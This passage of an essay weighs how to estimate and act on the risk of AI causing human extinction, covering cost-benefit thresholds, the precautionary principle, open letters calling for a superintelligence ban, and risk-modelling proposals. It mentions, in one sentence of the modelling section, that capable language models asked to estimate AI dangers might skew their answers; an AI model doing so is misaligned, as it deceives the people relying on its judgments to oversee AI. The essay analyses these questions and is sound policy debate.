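Narayanan and Kapoor admit that some of their proposals, such as encouraging companies to release models that anyone can download and modify, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing these proposals cautiously for now while preparing to change course. This approach is reasonable only if an uncontrollable superintelligence is unlikely to arrive before anyone can change course, so it relies on a forecast they decline to give.

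In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting website Metaculus, made this objection to their 2024 essay. They had written that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and she asked by how much. They had also recommended policies compatible with a range of risk estimates, and she asked what range. A reader of the essay added that if forecasts are too unreliable to justify restrictions, they are also too unreliable to show that restrictions would backfire.

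The estimate of risk hidden in a policy decision can be calculated in simple cases. Suppose a set of restrictions would cost $1 trillion and cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, so preventing 8 billion deaths would be worth about $80,000 trillion. The restrictions are worth their cost if the risk is above about 1 in 8,000. A government that accepted these figures but rejected the restrictions as too expensive would be treating the risk as lower than that.

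A government that rejects restrictions on AI may have reasons other than a low estimate of the risk. Governments refuse to imprison people without trial even where doing so might prevent crime, and nobody can infer from this what they think the crime rate would be. Narayanan and Kapoor object to restrictions partly on such grounds. Hickman is right that they rely on estimates, but we can't always infer those estimates from a policy.

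She also argues that numbers are clearer than phrases such as "very unlikely", and that they can be useful even without close precedents. On 11 February 2022, Metaculus forecasters gave a 70% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine that year, two days after Al Jazeera published an article titled "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on 24 February. But those forecasters got fresh evidence every week and only had to look months ahead.

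One of her own examples shows how easily people mishandle very small probabilities. A person puts the risk from AI at one in a million. They also see a 1% chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down the American power grid for a day, which would raise their estimate to one in a thousand. But 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, so their present estimate should be at least ten times higher than it is. Nobody could have caught the mistake if she had written "very unlikely" instead of using numbers.

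### Precaution without exact figures

Some people think that governments can act without settling the probability. Chappell thinks that even a 1% chance justifies urgent research and precautions. He reasons that nobody can be confident either that superintelligence is more than a decade away or that humanity would survive it for long. He leaves open what the precautions should be.

He doesn't need a risk anywhere near 1% to justify research. On the same figures as before, a $1 billion programme that reduced the risk by only a thousandth would be worth its cost if the risk was above 1 in 80,000. But a ban that cost $100 trillion in lost growth and medicine, and cut the risk by only a tenth because some countries ignored it, would be worthwhile only if the risk was above 1.25%. The AI experts' median in the tournament was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%, so the decision on a ban would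 depend on which group's estimate was used.

The same distinction appears in law and philosophy. According to *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, the version of the principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment covers only cost-effective measures, while stronger versions can require caution even when it fails a cost-benefit analysis. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that because the science of AI's threat to humanity is unsettled, international law could in theory require precautionary regulation. It adds that opponents use the same uncertainty as a reason to do nothing. Uncertainty alone can't settle whether to regulate, because that also depends on what the precautions would cost and whether they would work.

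Strong versions could also justify action against any danger that someone can imagine, as could cost-benefit calculations that treat extinction as almost infinitely bad. Narayanan and Kapoor compare such calculations to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal punishment outweighs any earthly sacrifice. Bouchard raised a similar problem in reply to Chappell, asking whether everyone should give Hinduism more than a 1% chance of being true, since far more scientists and philosophers believe in it than in near-term AGI and the stakes are also very large.

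Stopping AI could also conceivably lead to catastrophe. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, argues in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (2026) that AI is more likely to save humanity than destroy it, for example by designing a universal vaccine. A rule that forbids any action that could conceivably end in catastrophe would then forbid both building AI and stopping it.

Mathers offers a partial answer by asking for evidence before giving a danger much weight. For AGI, his evidence is that companies are trying to build it. He starts from a 25% chance of AGI within a century, spreads it evenly to get 2.5% per decade, and cuts that to a fifth for the coming decade to be cautious. He thinks the resulting 0.5% is still worth worrying about. He admits that the 25% is a guess, but requiring some evidence is enough to exclude most imagined dangers. His argument supports research and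 monitoring more clearly than it supports a ban.

### Signatures as evidence

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. The statement gave no argument or probability, so readers could judge it only by who had signed it.

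The signatures were good evidence that serious people were worried, which many critics had denied. They were much weaker evidence about the size of the risk, because someone who put it at 1% and someone who put it at 50% could both sign, and many signatories had influenced one another.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Max Tegmark leads, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be done "safely and controllably", and until the public strongly supports it (Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The signatories include Hinton, Bengio, five Nobel laureates, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The Future of Life Institute has since counted 71,390 signatures. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety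 Newsletter #65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. That breadth is some evidence of public support, but signatures from non-experts such as Prince Harry are not evidence about whether a superintelligence would be controllable.

Tegmark said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence and that experts want to ban it. In the institute's poll, only 5% supported the present lack of regulation, but the other 95% could include people who wanted only modest rules. In the same poll, 64% wanted to wait for scientific agreement on safety. The list of signatories shows only that some experts want a ban.

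The statement's condition about scientific consensus makes sense only if people can become experts on controlling a superintelligence before one exists. If that is impossible, the statement amounts to a demand for a permanent ban. But before detonating a nuclear bomb, physicists in 1945 reached a well-founded view on whether it would ignite the atmosphere, because they had a tested theory. The signatories can consistently believe that nobody has such a theory of AI now and that someone might develop one.

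Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, describes the dispute that followed in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The policy analyst Dean Ball objected to waiting for proof of safety because he couldn't see how the necessary research could continue under a ban. He said he would have kept quiet if the statement had simply opposed superintelligence forever. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who also signed, because he had thought the requirement for proof was a concession to people like Ball. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can prove a superintelligence safe and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level.

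Kaplan objects that no test separates a superintelligence from current AI, so an effective ban would have to stop all related research. Tegmark answers such complaints by saying that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that child labour laws are far easier to put into practice, and he has a point, because a parliament can choose an age. It would be harder to choose a measure of superintelligence. It would also be harder to decide whose agreement counts as a scientific consensus, because safety researchers might never agree that superintelligence was safe, while company staff might agree too soon.

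### What each side has to gain

Kaplan suspects that alarm about Anthropic's Mythos model was useful publicity before the company sold shares to the public. But AI executives would be worse off if frightened voters demanded a ban, and Kokotajlo remembers hearing at OpenAI that the company had to persuade the public to support AGI or people wouldn't let it be built. An executive's warning could be marketing or an admission against the executive's own interests, and outsiders usually can't tell which.

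Narayanan and Kapoor criticize researchers on different grounds, arguing that people often go into AI because they believe it can change the world and then work among colleagues who agree. They write that giving a high probability of doom has become a way for safety researchers to show commitment. They also think forecasting attracts people who already worry about AI.

Sceptics also have commitments. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, write that much of their work aims to put the view of AI as normal technology on a firmer intellectual footing, so their reputation would suffer if that view were wrong. Their 2024 essay lists reasons why forecasters might overestimate the risk but omits reasons why they might underestimate it, on the grounds that people who want to restrict freedom bear the burden of proof. That rule is fair in a political debate, but anyone trying to estimate the risk has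 to consider both sets of reasons.

None of these motives shows that anyone is mistaken, but they do affect how much a person's opinion should count. A biased opinion can still be informative. Suppose a safety researcher would call a system dangerous 90% of the time if it is dangerous, and 60% of the time if it isn't. A warning from this researcher multiplies the odds of danger by only 1.5 (90 ÷ 60), while an assurance that the system is safe cuts the odds to a quarter of their previous value (10 ÷ 40). Similarly, a company's announcement that its own model is dangerous may deserve more weight than its assurance that the model is safe, unless the company profits from the alarm.

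### What risk modellers propose

Some specialists hope to replace single guesses about catastrophe with models that divide it into steps. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to do this. Its example is a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors, which estimated the chance of a major accident from the failures that could lead to it. The workshop dealt mainly with criminals or terrorists who use AI for cyberattacks or weapons, and with some of the ways people could lose control of AI.

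A model of cyberattacks might start with how many attackers there are, how often they strike, how likely they are to succeed at each step and how much damage they do. Experts look at an AI's results on hacking tests and estimate a range for how much the AI would change each number. A computer then runs the model many times with values drawn from those ranges to estimate a range for yearly damage.

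Tests of AI don't measure most of what these risk models need, such as how real attackers and defenders respond to each other. Modellers fill the gap with expert judgment, which Jackson and colleagues describe as partly a way to compensate for weak tests. Few people know enough about both AI and, say, biological weapons to give useful estimates. Superforecasters might replace experts on some questions, but it isn't clear that they can judge how much an AI would help with one technical step of an attack. Some modellers have asked language models to give estimates in place of experts. This costs little, but it uses AI to judge the dangers of AI, and more capable models might skew their answers.

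Dividing a risk into steps can also mislead. An attacker with a 50% chance of success at each of five steps has about a 3% chance of completing them all if the steps are independent, but a 50% chance if an AI good enough for one step is good enough for all of them. Most modellers assume independence, although AI's abilities tend to improve together.

Insurers can check a flood model against past floods, but nobody can check a model of AI catastrophe this way because none has happened. The workshop's participants suggested checking parts of a model instead. For example, researchers could give some novice hackers an AI, measure how much better they do than novices without one, and compare the difference with the experts' estimate. Governments could also use several models and look for where they agree. Two models might give very different figures for the damage but rank the same precaution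 first. Such agreement is weaker evidence if both models rely on the same experts.

Each model covers only the scenarios somebody thought of, so its total risk estimate is often a minimum. Such an estimate can show that a risk is large enough to act on, but not that a system is safe.

To reduce conflicts of interest, the participants wanted different organisations to advise AI companies and to audit them. Some favoured a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which compares models from many independent teams. They noted that governments have pressed the IPCC towards cautious conclusions, and expected AI companies to put similar pressure on a body for AI.

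### Judgments that experts can't make for the public

Even with a well-tested model, a government would still have to decide how much risk to accept. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would want a figure about a thousand times lower before calling themselves techno-optimists. More evidence might bring their estimates closer, but they could still disagree about which risks are tolerable.

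Kaplan points out that societies accept over a million road deaths every year for the convenience of driving. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, which some people consider its worst effect, while others care mainly about people alive now. Even if everyone agreed that superintelligence had a 1% chance of killing humanity and a 50% chance of curing most diseases, a dying patient and a healthy parent might want different policies, and AI researchers have no special authority to choose between them.

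The 2025 statement roughly reflects this division, since it leaves judgments about control to scientists and makes the public's consent a separate condition. But even the first condition involves a value judgment, because it includes the word "safely". Scientists might one day agree that they had reduced the risk of losing control to 1 in 10,000, but everyone who would have to live with that risk should have a say in whether it is safe enough.
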